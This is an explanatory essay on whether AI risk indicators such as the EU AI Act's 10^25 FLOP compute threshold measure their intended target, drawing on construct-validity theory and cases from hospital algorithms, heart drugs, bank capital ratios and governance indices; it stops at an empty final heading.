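# Testing whether AI risk indicators measure the wrong thing

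## What AI risk indicators are and how one can measure the wrong thing

An AI risk indicator is a measured quantity or category that triggers or informs a decision about who gets closer oversight. Regulators use indicators to choose which models to examine, which products need checks before sale and which mergers to challenge. They need indicators because they cannot directly measure the properties that worry them, such as how much a model would help an amateur make a pathogen. A law can instead refer to the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, which anyone with the training records can count.

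An indicator's *target* is the property it should track. Psychologists, who have measured traits such as anxiety and intelligence indirectly for decades, call the target a *construct*. A *rival variable* is a different property that the indicator might track instead. For example, if the indicator is a count of the arithmetic operations used to train a model, an obvious rival is the developer's budget, since computing costs money. If the count followed budgets and little else, inspectors who relied on it would go to the richest developers, whatever their models could do.

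### Three indicators in use

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known *compute threshold*. Under *Article 51* on the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's guide to the law, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which adds or multiplies two numbers. Such a model counts as one "with systemic risk". Its provider must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

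Using training compute to indicate systemic risk under the AI Act requires two inferences, from compute to capability and from capability to harm, and either could be weak. *Recital 111* on the AI Act Service Desk, part of the law's explanatory preamble, describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Capability then stands in for systemic risk, which the law defines, in the wording that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reproduces, through a model's reach or its negative effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The recital also says that thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and associated risk, a claim that data can support or undermine.

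*Risk tiers* are ordered categories, each with its own duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists the law's four tiers for AI systems: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The law bans nine practices in the top tier, including social scoring. The high tier includes software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people for credit, and providers of such systems must meet requirements that include conformity assessment and registration. The target is the risk of serious harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, but a system's tier depends mostly on the use its maker intends for it. A carefully built CV sorter and a carelessly built one will usually land in the same tier, so the rival variable to worry about is the product's line of business.

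*Concentration measures* describe how unevenly firms divide a market or a resource. The most common is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Four firms with 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market give

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000,

and a monopoly gives 10,000. If the two smallest of the four merge, the index rises by 400. Under the merger guidelines that the US antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800 is presumptively harmful to competition, so this one would be in trouble. The index stands in for market power, roughly the ability to raise prices or let quality slip without losing customers. It also depends heavily on where the analyst draws the edge of the market. Count the same four firms as part of "software" instead of "AI models" and their shares shrink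 to almost nothing, with no change in what they can do to their customers.

### A reading test that measures eyesight

The remaining terms are easier to learn from a simpler example than a frontier model. Suppose a school wants to find the children who need extra reading lessons. It gives every pupil a passage printed in very small type and ten questions about it. Reading skill is the target, and eyesight is the rival variable.

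*Reliability* is the share of a score's variation that is not random error. The usual way to check it is to repeat the test and see whether the scores stay about the same. Some indicators fail this check. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes a New York teacher whose official effectiveness score went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. The small-print test is much more reliable, because a child's eyes change little from one week to the next.

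*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports treating an indicator as a measure of its target. Jacobs and Wallach stress that it is a matter of degree and requires argument as well as numbers, so no single result settles it. Two kinds of evidence matter most here. *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same target, such as a teacher's rating after hearing each child read aloud from a large-print book. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that the indicator can be distinguished from measures of rival variables. To test this, the school would need to compare its scores with eye chart results.

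Discriminant validity requires two measures to correlate only to the extent that the underlying properties do, according to Jacobs and Wallach. The correlation need not be zero. Children who see badly probably read less and get less practice, so even a perfect reading test would correlate somewhat with eyesight. The correlation is a problem when it is stronger than the one between reading ability and eyesight themselves.

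### Why reliable and correlated is not enough

Take the worst case, in which the test score contains no reading skill at all. Put every variable on a scale with an average of zero and a variance of one, and let

score = 0.9 × eyesight + random error.

Eyesight then accounts for 0.9² = 0.81 of the variation in scores, and error for the other 0.19. The test's reliability is therefore 0.81, which looks respectable. Suppose that eyesight and reading skill correlate at 0.5 among these children, and that the error is unrelated to either. Scores then correlate with reading skill at 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. A school that checked its test only against good measures of reading would find a clear positive relationship and might well keep the test, without discovering that scores correlate with eyesight at 0.9.

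Even if the correlation of 0.45 is real, the test fails individual children. It sends the short-sighted girl who reads novels to remedial lessons and misses the sharp-eyed boy who can barely read. It also becomes misleading when circumstances change, because its scores correlate with reading only through eyesight. If the school hands out glasses, scores will jump before anyone reads any better, and a head teacher who trusts the test will conclude that the reading problem has gone away. A compute threshold could fail in the same way if compute predicted dangerous capability only because the developers who could afford the most of it had also hired the best researchers.

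More data of the same kind would not help. *Measurement error* is the gap between a score and what it should represent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on using language models to judge other models' output, divides this error into random and systematic parts. Repeating a measurement averages out the random part but leaves the systematic part unchanged, so giving the small-print test a thousand times would only measure eyesight more precisely.

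Agreement with a second indicator can also mislead if both have the same flaw. Two small-print tests, for example, will agree closely. Jacobs and Wallach make this point about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest, so its scores would probably agree with those of any other tool built on arrests. That agreement would provide no information about crimes that never led to an arrest or about arrests of innocent people.

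### Where the idea comes from

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic account of construct validity. They had served on an American Psychological Association committee that tried, between 1950 and 1954, to specify what research a psychological test needs before publication. A test is easy to validate when there is a criterion to check it against. For a test that selects pilots, the criterion is who learns to fly. But many traits have no outcome that everyone would accept as the trait itself.

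Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe an imaginary test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety. The test might equally measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat over failed exams. Correlations with friends' ratings of tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68) support the anxiety interpretation. Near-zero correlations with social class, vocational aim and values make it fairly safe to rule out ambition. Cronbach and Meehl also warn that a correlation can be too strong. They expect items in an intelligence test for schoolchildren to correlate somewhat with age, but an item that correlated 0.95 with age would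 be suspect.

Four years later Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned that suspicion into a general requirement. A new test has to agree with other measures of the same trait and disagree enough with measures of different traits. Their classic example of a failure is a test of "social intelligence" that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Its parts correlated with one another no better than they did with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness. Campbell and Fiske also distinguished more sharply between reliability, which is agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods as similar as possible, and validity, for which the methods should be as different as possible. The matrix in the title is a grid of correlations that shows both kinds of agreement.

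Regulators of advanced AI are more like those psychologists than like a flight school. The disasters they want to prevent are rare or have not happened, so they have no long list of past cases to test a threshold against. They have to build the argument from partial evidence, including evidence about what the threshold does not track.

### Four ways to go wrong

An indicator can *measure something extra*, as the small-print test also measures eyesight. Psychometricians call this construct irrelevance. Compute thresholds may partly measure budgets, and the HHI may partly reflect how the market is defined. When this happens, the indicator correlates with the extra variable more strongly than the target can explain.

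An indicator can also *miss part of the target*. The National Research Council's *High Stakes* (1999), a report on school testing, calls this construct underrepresentation and names it and construct irrelevance as the major threats to construct validity. A reading test that uses only short stories, for example, leaves out the reading of instructions and timetables. The compute count in the AI Act covers work done before a model's deployment, including pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. It omits the computing a model uses to answer its users and the tools it can call on. The drafters evidently saw this gap, since the Commission may also designate a model below the compute threshold based on factors such as its users, autonomy and access to tools. Checking for irrelevant influences, such as the effect of eyesight on reading scores, would not reveal this kind of fault.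 Finding it requires examining cases the indicator passed over.

*Drift* occurs when technology changes the relation between an indicator and its target while the threshold stays the same. The AI Act's threshold is subject to two kinds of drift that call for opposite corrections. Recital 111 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the target rises as those models improve. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has objected to a proposed US rule with the same threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, arguing that leading models now use about a hundred times as much, as EconoTimes reported in *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. By that standard, the threshold has become too low. But better algorithms let developers reach any given level of ability with less computing, so if the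 target is a fixed capacity to do serious harm, the threshold becomes too high over time. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission's guidance describes it as under review. The Commission can't decide whether to raise or lower the threshold without first deciding which of these two targets the law is meant to track.

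Finally, an indicator can be *changed by those it governs*. Teachers who know which passage will be on a reading test will drill their pupils on it, and scores will rise without any improvement in reading. A developer might likewise stop a training run just short of the threshold, or shift effort to techniques that the indicator doesn't count. This differs from drift, which would happen even if the threshold were secret. It also limits what any earlier test can prove, because data from before the rule took effect describes developers who had no reason to care where the threshold was, even if the correlation is good.

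### Choosing the measure is already a decision

In *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI*, Jacobs (2021) argues that technical decisions about measurement are themselves a form of governance, rather than details to work out after politicians have settled what they want. Her example is a company that wants to promote its best employees and measures quality by average salary over the past three years. This measure carries old pay gaps between men and women into the next round of promotions, even though nobody voted for that. Jacobs also counts the consequences of using a measure as part of its validity, because people act on the measure and so change the world it describes. She concedes that including consequences is not an obvious choice. One can reasonably hold that whether a test measures reading and whether schools ought to use it are separate questions, and that combining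 them makes both harder to answer.

Her main argument holds despite that objection. It also applies to the AI Act, even though the threshold is in the Act's published text. Recital 111 explains why the law needs an initial threshold, but not why it should be 10^25 rather than 10^24 or 10^26. Each step in that exponent is a factor of ten in computing, and it changes which companies have to notify the Commission.

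## Indicators in other fields that tracked the wrong variable, and how this was found

Researchers in medicine, banking and corporate finance have had decades to check their indicators, and they have found that some tracked the wrong thing.

### Health spending as a measure of illness

Many US hospitals and insurers run care management programs that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointment slots. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to pick out the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the largest of these tools. At the hospital they studied, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put a patient forward for the program, and a score above the 55th prompted the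 patient's own doctor to consider it.

The software was meant to predict patients' future need for care, but it used the past year's insurance claims to predict how much they would cost in the next year. Sicker patients do cost more, but spending also depends on whether people can get to a clinic, find childcare and trust their doctor. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. The software did not use race as an input, but its predictions still reflected this gap because it was predicting cost.

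Obermeyer and colleagues had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. They first compared the software's scores with later costs, and the software did well. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. They then compared the scores with health, measured by the number of active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. To estimate the effect on enrollment, they simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group that qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

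A count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of illness too, since a doctor has to diagnose each one. People who see doctors less often collect fewer diagnoses, so the count probably understates the racial gap. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other laboratory measures also showed Black patients to be sicker at the same score.

The error would have been hard to catch with an ordinary accuracy test. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new versions of the software, one each to predict total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and chronic conditions. Each version predicted its own outcome and the other two reasonably well, so their high convergent validity did not help anyone choose between them. But the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% in the version trained on total costs and 26.7% in the version trained on chronic conditions.

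The hospital was already using the scores in 2013, and the software was still in use nationwide when the paper appeared in October 2019. Health researchers had known for at least two decades that the US spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same level of need. The Society of Actuaries had evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, but judged them by how well they predicted costs. Doctors' judgment did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

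Nobody knows how many people became sicker because they did not get a place. The manufacturer measured the size of the error by repeating the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers tried predicting a mixture of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

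### A steady heartbeat as a measure of survival

People who have premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s several drugs could suppress these beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, believing they would prevent deaths. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved such drugs on evidence that they suppressed the beats, without requiring proof that patients lived longer.

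*How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) describes how this happened, relying on a history by the philosopher Bennett Holman that Leefmann assumes to be correct. The FDA and drug companies held a conference to settle whether trials had to count deaths or could use the cheaper measure. The conference's leader, a cardiologist with company support, blocked critical discussion of the theory that suppressing the beats saves lives. Several FDA officials acknowledged that suppression did not guarantee a benefit, but the agency accepted the measure anyway.

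Suppression of extra heartbeats showed that a drug had changed the heart's rhythm. Observational studies had found a real link between extra beats and death, but they did not show what would happen when a drug removed the beats. The beats might be a sign of a damaged heart rather than the cause of death. The drug might also cause harm that a heart monitor would not record.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this by counting deaths. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), the investigators first gave the drugs to 2,309 patients to see whether any of them suppressed the extra beats. In 1,727 patients, about three quarters, one did. The investigators then randomly assigned these patients to an active drug or a placebo. This made the trial an unusually strict test of the indicator, because everyone in the comparison already counted as a success by that measure.

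After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. The final count, in Journal Watch (1991), was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%). A third drug, moricizine, soon produced similar results.

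Warning signs appeared before the trial. Testing Treatments' *Drugs to correct heart rhythm abnormalities in patients having a heart attack* describes a 1983 systematic review of earlier trials, which found no evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. Doctors kept using them for nearly another decade.

The number of resulting deaths is disputed. Maloney (1989) reported in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine* that, by manufacturers' estimates, more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the trial results came out. If all of them had faced the extra risk seen in the trial, 4.8 percentage points over ten months, the drugs would have killed about 9,700 of them. This figure is rough because many of them may have differed from the trial's patients. For rhythm drugs in general, *Testing Treatments* cites an estimate of tens of thousands of deaths a year at the peak.

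In *Impact of the food and drug administration approval of flecainide and encainide*, Anderson, Pratt and colleagues compared national death rates from coronary disease with sales of the drugs. The death rate kept falling along its earlier trend while sales rose and then collapsed, and they concluded that the new drugs could not have caused as many as 6,000 extra deaths a year. That conclusion depends on their forecast of what the death rate would have been without the drugs. The trial had a placebo group and needed no forecast, so its finding that the drugs killed patients like those enrolled holds whichever national estimate is right.

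### Risk weights as a measure of a bank's safety

A bank's *capital* is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. Regulators want each bank to have enough of it to survive a bad year. They judge this by one of two ratios:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If the average risk weight of its assets is 40%, its risk-weighted ratio is 10%. The weights exist because a dollar lent to a shaky property developer is riskier than a dollar of government bonds. But if the bank adopts a new model that cuts the average weight to 20%, its risk-weighted ratio doubles to 20%, even though it can absorb no more losses than before.

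The Basel Accord of 1988, which set international capital rules for banks, had five fixed risk weights, and a supervisor could work out a bank's capital ratio with pen and paper. From 1996 the rules allowed banks to use their own models for market risk. The 2004 revision, Basel II, did the same for loans and set lower capital requirements for banks that used such models. In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) estimate that a large bank might have to set thousands of parameters in its loan models, often from 20 to 30 years of data. They suspected that the resulting ratios reflected modeling choices and noise as well as risk.

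Haldane and Madouros tested whether banks' risk-weighted capital ratios and leverage ratios predicted which banks failed in the financial crisis. They studied about 100 banks that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006. They counted 37 of these as failed because they later went into resolution (an orderly winding-up or restructuring) or needed government intervention. The average risk-weighted ratios of the failed banks and the survivors did not differ significantly. The average leverage ratio of the failed banks was 1.2 percentage points lower, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. When both ratios were included in one regression, only the leverage ratio helped to predict failure.

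This is decent evidence against the weights, though it covers 37 failures in a single crisis, and a government's decision to rescue a bank depends on politics as well as on the bank's health. The comparison shows that the weighted ratio tracked failure poorly at the biggest banks, but it doesn't show what the ratio tracked instead. In the hospital study, Obermeyer and colleagues could name the rival variable and measure it.

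The result reversed among smaller banks. Haldane and Madouros ran the same test on about 8,500 US banks, 442 of which had failed since 2007. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio on its own did not. When the regression included both ratios, a higher leverage ratio was associated with more failures.

Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. The first is that US banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which treats all assets alike and so may have pushed them toward riskier ones. If so, leverage may have worked well among the global banks partly because many of them did not yet have to meet a target for it. The second is that risk weights work better for small banks with simple loans, but a further experiment counts somewhat against this. Haldane and Madouros fitted a model with several indicators to random samples of 100 small banks and used it to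 predict failures among the rest. It did worse than a model that gave every bank the same chance of failing.

Later studies mostly support the split by size. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang analyzed 417 failures between 2008 and 2012 and found that leverage was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones. Aikman and colleagues (2021) found that simple indicators such as leverage often beat more complex ones in a sample of large banks from several countries. The Clearing House, a banking group, disagrees in American Banker's *Setting the record straight on why leverage ratio must change*, citing its own test of the two ratios as evidence that leverage measures risk badly. The article argues for lowering the US leverage requirement, which would benefit the group's members, but it is correct that leverage does not account for risk.

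Regulators ended up using both ratios. Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) explain on a Bank of England staff blog that, under the post-crisis Basel III rules, the risk-weighted ratio requires more capital for riskier activities, while the leverage ratio limits a bank's overall size whatever it holds. The leverage ratio therefore still constrains a bank that understates its risks, while the risk-weighted ratio constrains one that holds many risky assets.

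Risk weights had been in international use for 19 years when the financial crisis began in 2007, although banks had been allowed to model the risk of their own loans for only a few years. No one can say how much the weights contributed to the crisis, but they falsely reassured supervisors about some of the banks that governments later had to rescue.

### Lists of company rules as a measure of good governance

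Finance researchers often want to know whether well-governed companies are worth more. Governance is hard to observe directly, so they combine features they can observe, such as the number of independent directors, into an index. *Corporate Governance Indices and Construct Validity*, by Black and Yurtoglu, summarizes a study they did with three colleagues on whether such indices measure what their names suggest.

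The best-known example, the G index of 2003, counts 24 takeover defenses, rules that make it harder for an outsider to buy control of a company. The index appeared to predict company value. In 2009 other researchers argued that only six of the defenses predicted value and that the other 18 were noise. In 2014 another pair reported that those 18 predicted how likely a company was to become a takeover target. In 2016 a third group built an index from a different subset, which also predicted takeovers. Researchers thus drew at least four indices from the same list in 13 years, and it is hard to see all of them as measures of one thing called governance.

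Black and Yurtoglu argue that how well governance indices predict company value can't settle which one is best. An index might predict value because it happens to correlate with whatever drives it, and a sound index might fail to predict value because governance makes little difference to it, contrary to the theory. Cronbach and Meehl's imaginary sweating test had the same problem, since it predicted sweating without showing why.

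Black and his colleagues therefore compared the parts of their own indices with one another, in Brazil, India, South Korea and Turkey. They first had to let the parts differ between countries, because a common checklist would partly have measured each country's law. Having even one independent director distinguishes a Brazilian company from the many that have none, but it doesn't distinguish a Korean company, because Korean law requires at least a quarter of the board to be independent. The researchers grouped the features under headings such as board structure, disclosure and shareholder rights, and gave each heading a score.

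The researchers then checked the headings in two ways. They used *Cronbach's alpha*, a statistic that rises as the parts of an index correlate more closely, to see whether the features under each heading belonged together. Very high values would also have been a bad sign, since they would mean that supposedly different features were duplicates. They also used *principal component analysis*, which groups features by their correlations alone, regardless of heading. If the headings made sense, the groups should roughly match them.

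The results were milder than in the other three cases, and the overall index held up reasonably well in all four countries. Its headings correlated moderately with each other, as different aspects of one thing should. Some headings did not clearly measure anything coherent, and the researchers used the analysis to split board structure into board independence and board committees. Because the correlations were only moderate, a study that uses one heading or one feature to represent governance will probably leave out something important.

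The harm is harder to see in governance research than in a hospital. Researchers have argued for years over which index predicts what, and a reader who learns that "governance" raises company value often can't tell which practice raised it. Black and Yurtoglu point out that research in the field rarely addresses construct validity, and name only two earlier exceptions, from 2007 and 2008.

### What exposed the errors, and what could have exposed them sooner

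In the hospital, heart and bank cases, someone compared the indicator with a measure closer to the target. The closer measures were illness (as a measure of need), deaths instead of heartbeats, and actual bank failures instead of the risk of failure. Governance has no comparable outcome, and the closest that Black and his colleagues could get was a set of features chosen to mean something similar in each country, which they checked against one another.

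The hospital software would have been the easiest to check before adoption. The manufacturer only had to sort past patients by score and compare the later health of Black and white patients, as it did with its own data as soon as outsiders raised the issue. Milliman, which sells a rival risk score called MARA, used the same design a year after the paper appeared, sorting people by score and counting their chronic conditions over the following 12 months (Milliman, 2020).

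For the heart drugs, the check was to count deaths in trials that were already under way. One of these, a trial of lorcainide, finished in 1980. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that by week six, nine of the 48 patients on lorcainide had died, against one of the 47 on placebo. Yet the indicator favored the drug. Among patients whose heart traces were available that week, severe arrhythmias appeared in 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on placebo. Dead patients have no heart trace, so the deaths did not count against the drug on this measure. The researchers concluded that lorcainide worked against arrhythmias and noted that they had not designed the study to examine survival. *The true lorcainide story* (Chalmers, 2015) explains that they did not publish the study until 1993, when they saw that it could have served as a warning. Ten deaths were too few to settle whether lorcainide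 increased mortality, but they were reason enough to insist on a larger trial that counted deaths before approving similar drugs.

Bank regulators had a harder problem, because they could not wait for dozens of giant banks to fail. They could still have given every bank the same hypothetical portfolio and compared how much capital each would hold against it. Large differences would have shown that the risk weights depended on who did the modeling. The UK's Financial Services Authority ran such an exercise in 2009, after the crisis. The governance researchers needed even less to check an index, since anyone with the data to build one can correlate its parts before using it to predict anything.

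Regulators of advanced AI could adapt the bank exercise by giving several developers the same training records and checking whether they all report the same amount of compute.

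## Stating what the indicator should measure and what it must not be confused with

The makers of the hospital software wanted to predict patients' need for care, a phrase loose enough to cover both how sick people were and how much they would cost. Had they written down which of the two they meant, they would have known to check the scores against it. A written specification should come before any test. It has five parts:

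1. the target, in one sentence, with its unit and time horizon
2. the decision that the indicator serves
3. the rival variables
4. the expected sign and rough size of each relation, written before anyone looks at the data
5. the results that would count as failure

### Writing the specification

A target such as "dangerous AI" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. A target should be specific enough that an indicator can be shown to be wrong, such as "the number of active chronic conditions a patient will have twelve months from now". The unit should make clear both the scale and what is being scored. For example, training compute describes a model, a budget describes a developer, and a user count describes a product, which may run on several models.

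Broader claims need more evidence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) considers a model that solves International Math Olympiad problems. Solving them is reasonable evidence that the model can also solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker evidence of expert-level mathematical reasoning, which draws on abilities that the contest does not test.

Deciding what an indicator should measure matters because the same indicator can suit one use and fail at another. Virginia Apgar proposed her score in 1952 as a quick way to see whether a newborn needed help to breathe. Later studies found that the score did not predict specific neurological outcomes, but *The Apgar Score and Infant Mortality* points out that Apgar never intended it to.

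The list of rivals, meaning things the indicator might track instead of its target, can be short. A rival belongs on the list if tracking it instead of the target would send inspectors to different places. Good candidates are whatever produces the indicator, as money does for compute, and whatever has grown over the same years as the target.

Researchers have to make predictions before they see the data because they can explain almost any correlation afterwards. This problem is worse when measurement is easy. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026) describes a replication that used language models to label texts for annotation tasks from 21 published studies. With a handful of reworded prompts, the replicators could make virtually any hypothesis look statistically significant.

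The expected correlations can be rough, but they must rule out some results. *A COSMIN systematic review of instruments for evaluating health-related quality of life*, on patients with a rare swelling disorder, set its expected correlations in advance: 0.40 or more between questionnaires on similar topics, 0.10 to 0.40 for related but different topics, and below 0.30 for unrelated topics. The last two ranges overlap, so a correlation of 0.20 would fit both related and unrelated topics. A specification for an AI rule should avoid such overlaps so that a developer's lawyers can't exploit the ambiguity.

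Few researchers do this even in psychology, where the method began. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### The network of expected relations

Together, these predictions form what Cronbach and Meehl called a *nomological network*, a set of laws that connect the target to other things. The laws relate observable quantities to one another, the target to observables, and the target to other properties that nobody can observe directly. At least some of them must involve observables, or no observation could show the theory to be wrong. In Cronbach and Meehl's view, saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs, so a sketchy network leaves the concept vague.

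The network can include differences between groups. The psychologists Thurstone and Chave checked a questionnaire on attitudes toward the church by comparing the answers of churchgoers and non-churchgoers. Finding no difference would have cast serious doubt on the questionnaire, even though it was not meant to measure churchgoing itself, which people do for many reasons.

The definition of the target also determines which correlations are faults. Suppose a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, Cronbach and Meehl calculate that at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variation is unrelated to creativity. If the definition includes knowledge, the same correlation might not be a fault.

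Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that AI researchers usually work in the wrong order, building a benchmark for "reasoning" and interpreting it later. Freiesleben recommends defining the nomological network first, then designing tests for the narrow tasks in it, comparing the correlations with the network's predictions, and resolving any conflicts. Starting with the network makes it easier to notice that a benchmark leaves out part of what it is meant to measure.

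### The network as a set of inequalities

The economists Melissa Dell and Ashesh Rambachan put the network into mathematical form for a 2026 lecture at the US National Bureau of Economic Research. In the slides, Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, start from a menu of candidate measures and require each candidate *m* to meet three kinds of condition:

correlation of *m* with a related quantity ≥ *c*

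|correlation of *m* with a distinct quantity| ≤ *d*

(average of *m* in the high group − average in the low group) ÷ standard deviation of *m* ≥ *δ*

The researcher chooses *c*, *d* and *δ* from earlier evidence or expert judgment. In the small-print reading test example, reading skill and eyesight correlate at 0.5 among the pupils, so a school might require a correlation of at least *c* = 0.4 with reading skill and allow one of up to *d* = 0.6 with eyesight. The test's correlation with reading skill is 0.45, which is 0.05 above the minimum, but its correlation with eyesight is 0.9, which is 0.3 over the limit.

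Dell and Rambachan call these margins *slack* and recommend publishing all of them, so that readers can see which condition eliminated a candidate and whether a slightly different limit would have kept it. Publishing them also helps guard against a regulator who loosens the limits until a favorite indicator passes.

Several candidate indicators may meet every condition. If three indicators of dangerous capability did so and would flag 12, 15 and 40 models respectively, the regulator should report the range from 12 to 40. The true range could be wider, because with limited data a candidate near a limit may have passed or failed by luck.

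The method can't correct a bad menu, and it depends on the quality of the other measures in the network. Those measures need validating too, and the chain of validation has to stop somewhere. Dell and Rambachan suggest including at least some well-accepted measures built by a different method, and they prefer a few well-measured conditions to many poorly justified ones. They also say that how to formalize construct validity is still largely unresolved.

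The psychologist Denny Borsboom has a more basic objection, which Freiesleben quotes: "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." In Borsboom's view, a test measures a property only if the property exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben replies that such a cause would produce systematic correlations, so an indicator that lacks them is suspect on either view. That reply supports using the network to reject indicators, but an indicator that passes could still owe its correlations to some third factor, which is why the list of rivals matters so much.

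### Whether the components should agree

Many indicators combine several components, and whether those components should correlate depends on how they relate to the target. With *reflective* indicators, the target causes the components. A person's general intelligence affects how well they do on tests of reasoning, knowledge and memory, so the scores should rise and fall together. With *formative* indicators, the components make up the target. The Apgar score adds up 0 to 2 points each for a newborn's heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and color. *Should indicators be correlated?* (Blotenberg, Schang and Boywitt, 2022) explains that the score is equally useful whether or not these five correlate.

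Checks of internal agreement, such as Cronbach's alpha, therefore suit reflective indicators but can damage formative ones. Blotenberg and colleagues describe an asthma questionnaire whose developers compared two ways of choosing questions and found that choosing by statistical agreement would have dropped several that mattered greatly to patients. The same objection could apply to the corporate governance indices if good governance is a collection of separate practices.

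For formative indicators, *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* recommends other evidence, including whether the components cover the whole target, how they relate to outside variables and how much the result changes when a component is left out. A score for severe-harm capability that covers both weapons and cyberattacks is probably formative. A model that is good at only one of these is still dangerous, so a regulator would be making a serious mistake by dropping the weapons questions because they did not correlate with the cyberattack questions.

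Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, trace the idea to the sociologist H. M. Blalock in the 1960s and say that awareness of it spread after a 1991 paper by Bollen and Lennox. But they think two categories are too few. In their example, the target is how healthy people feel. People's own ratings of their health reflect it, and recent hospital stays help to cause it. Age also affects it, but they don't count age as a measure of it and call variables like this *covariates*.

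Training compute seems to help produce dangerous capability without being part of what the term means, which makes it more like age than like a hospital stay. If so, checking the compute count can't show that it is a valid indicator of dangerous capability. Only its relation to separate tests of capability can show that, and that relation can change over time.

### Measure or screen

An indicator that determines a developer's duties or fines should track the target closely across its whole range. A first screen is only used to choose which models need a more expensive test, so false alarms are tolerable but misses are serious.

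Suppose that 10 of 200 models are dangerous. One threshold flags 50 models, including all 10 dangerous ones. A stricter threshold flags 12, including 8 of the dangerous ones. Two-thirds of the models it flags are dangerous, compared with a fifth for the looser threshold. But the stricter threshold is a worse screen, because it misses two dangerous models in exchange for 38 fewer evaluations.

A screen may track a rival variable fairly closely without doing harm, provided that the dangerous models all score high on that variable too. If some score low, the screen can miss them. If compute mostly tracks budgets, for example, the missed models will be concentrated among cheap models from small developers. The regulator can find them only by testing some models below the threshold, preferably a random sample.

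A screen and its follow-up test also need to measure the same thing. England's hospital inspectorate, the Care Quality Commission, used a risk score built from about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and whistleblower reports, to choose which hospitals to inspect first. Blotenberg and colleagues report that the score failed to predict the inspectors' ratings. The score may have been too crude or the inspections unreliable. Blotenberg and colleagues add another explanation, that the two combined different aspects of quality. The inspectors rated services on whether they were safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led, so there was little reason to expect close agreement with the score.

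### A specification for a compute threshold

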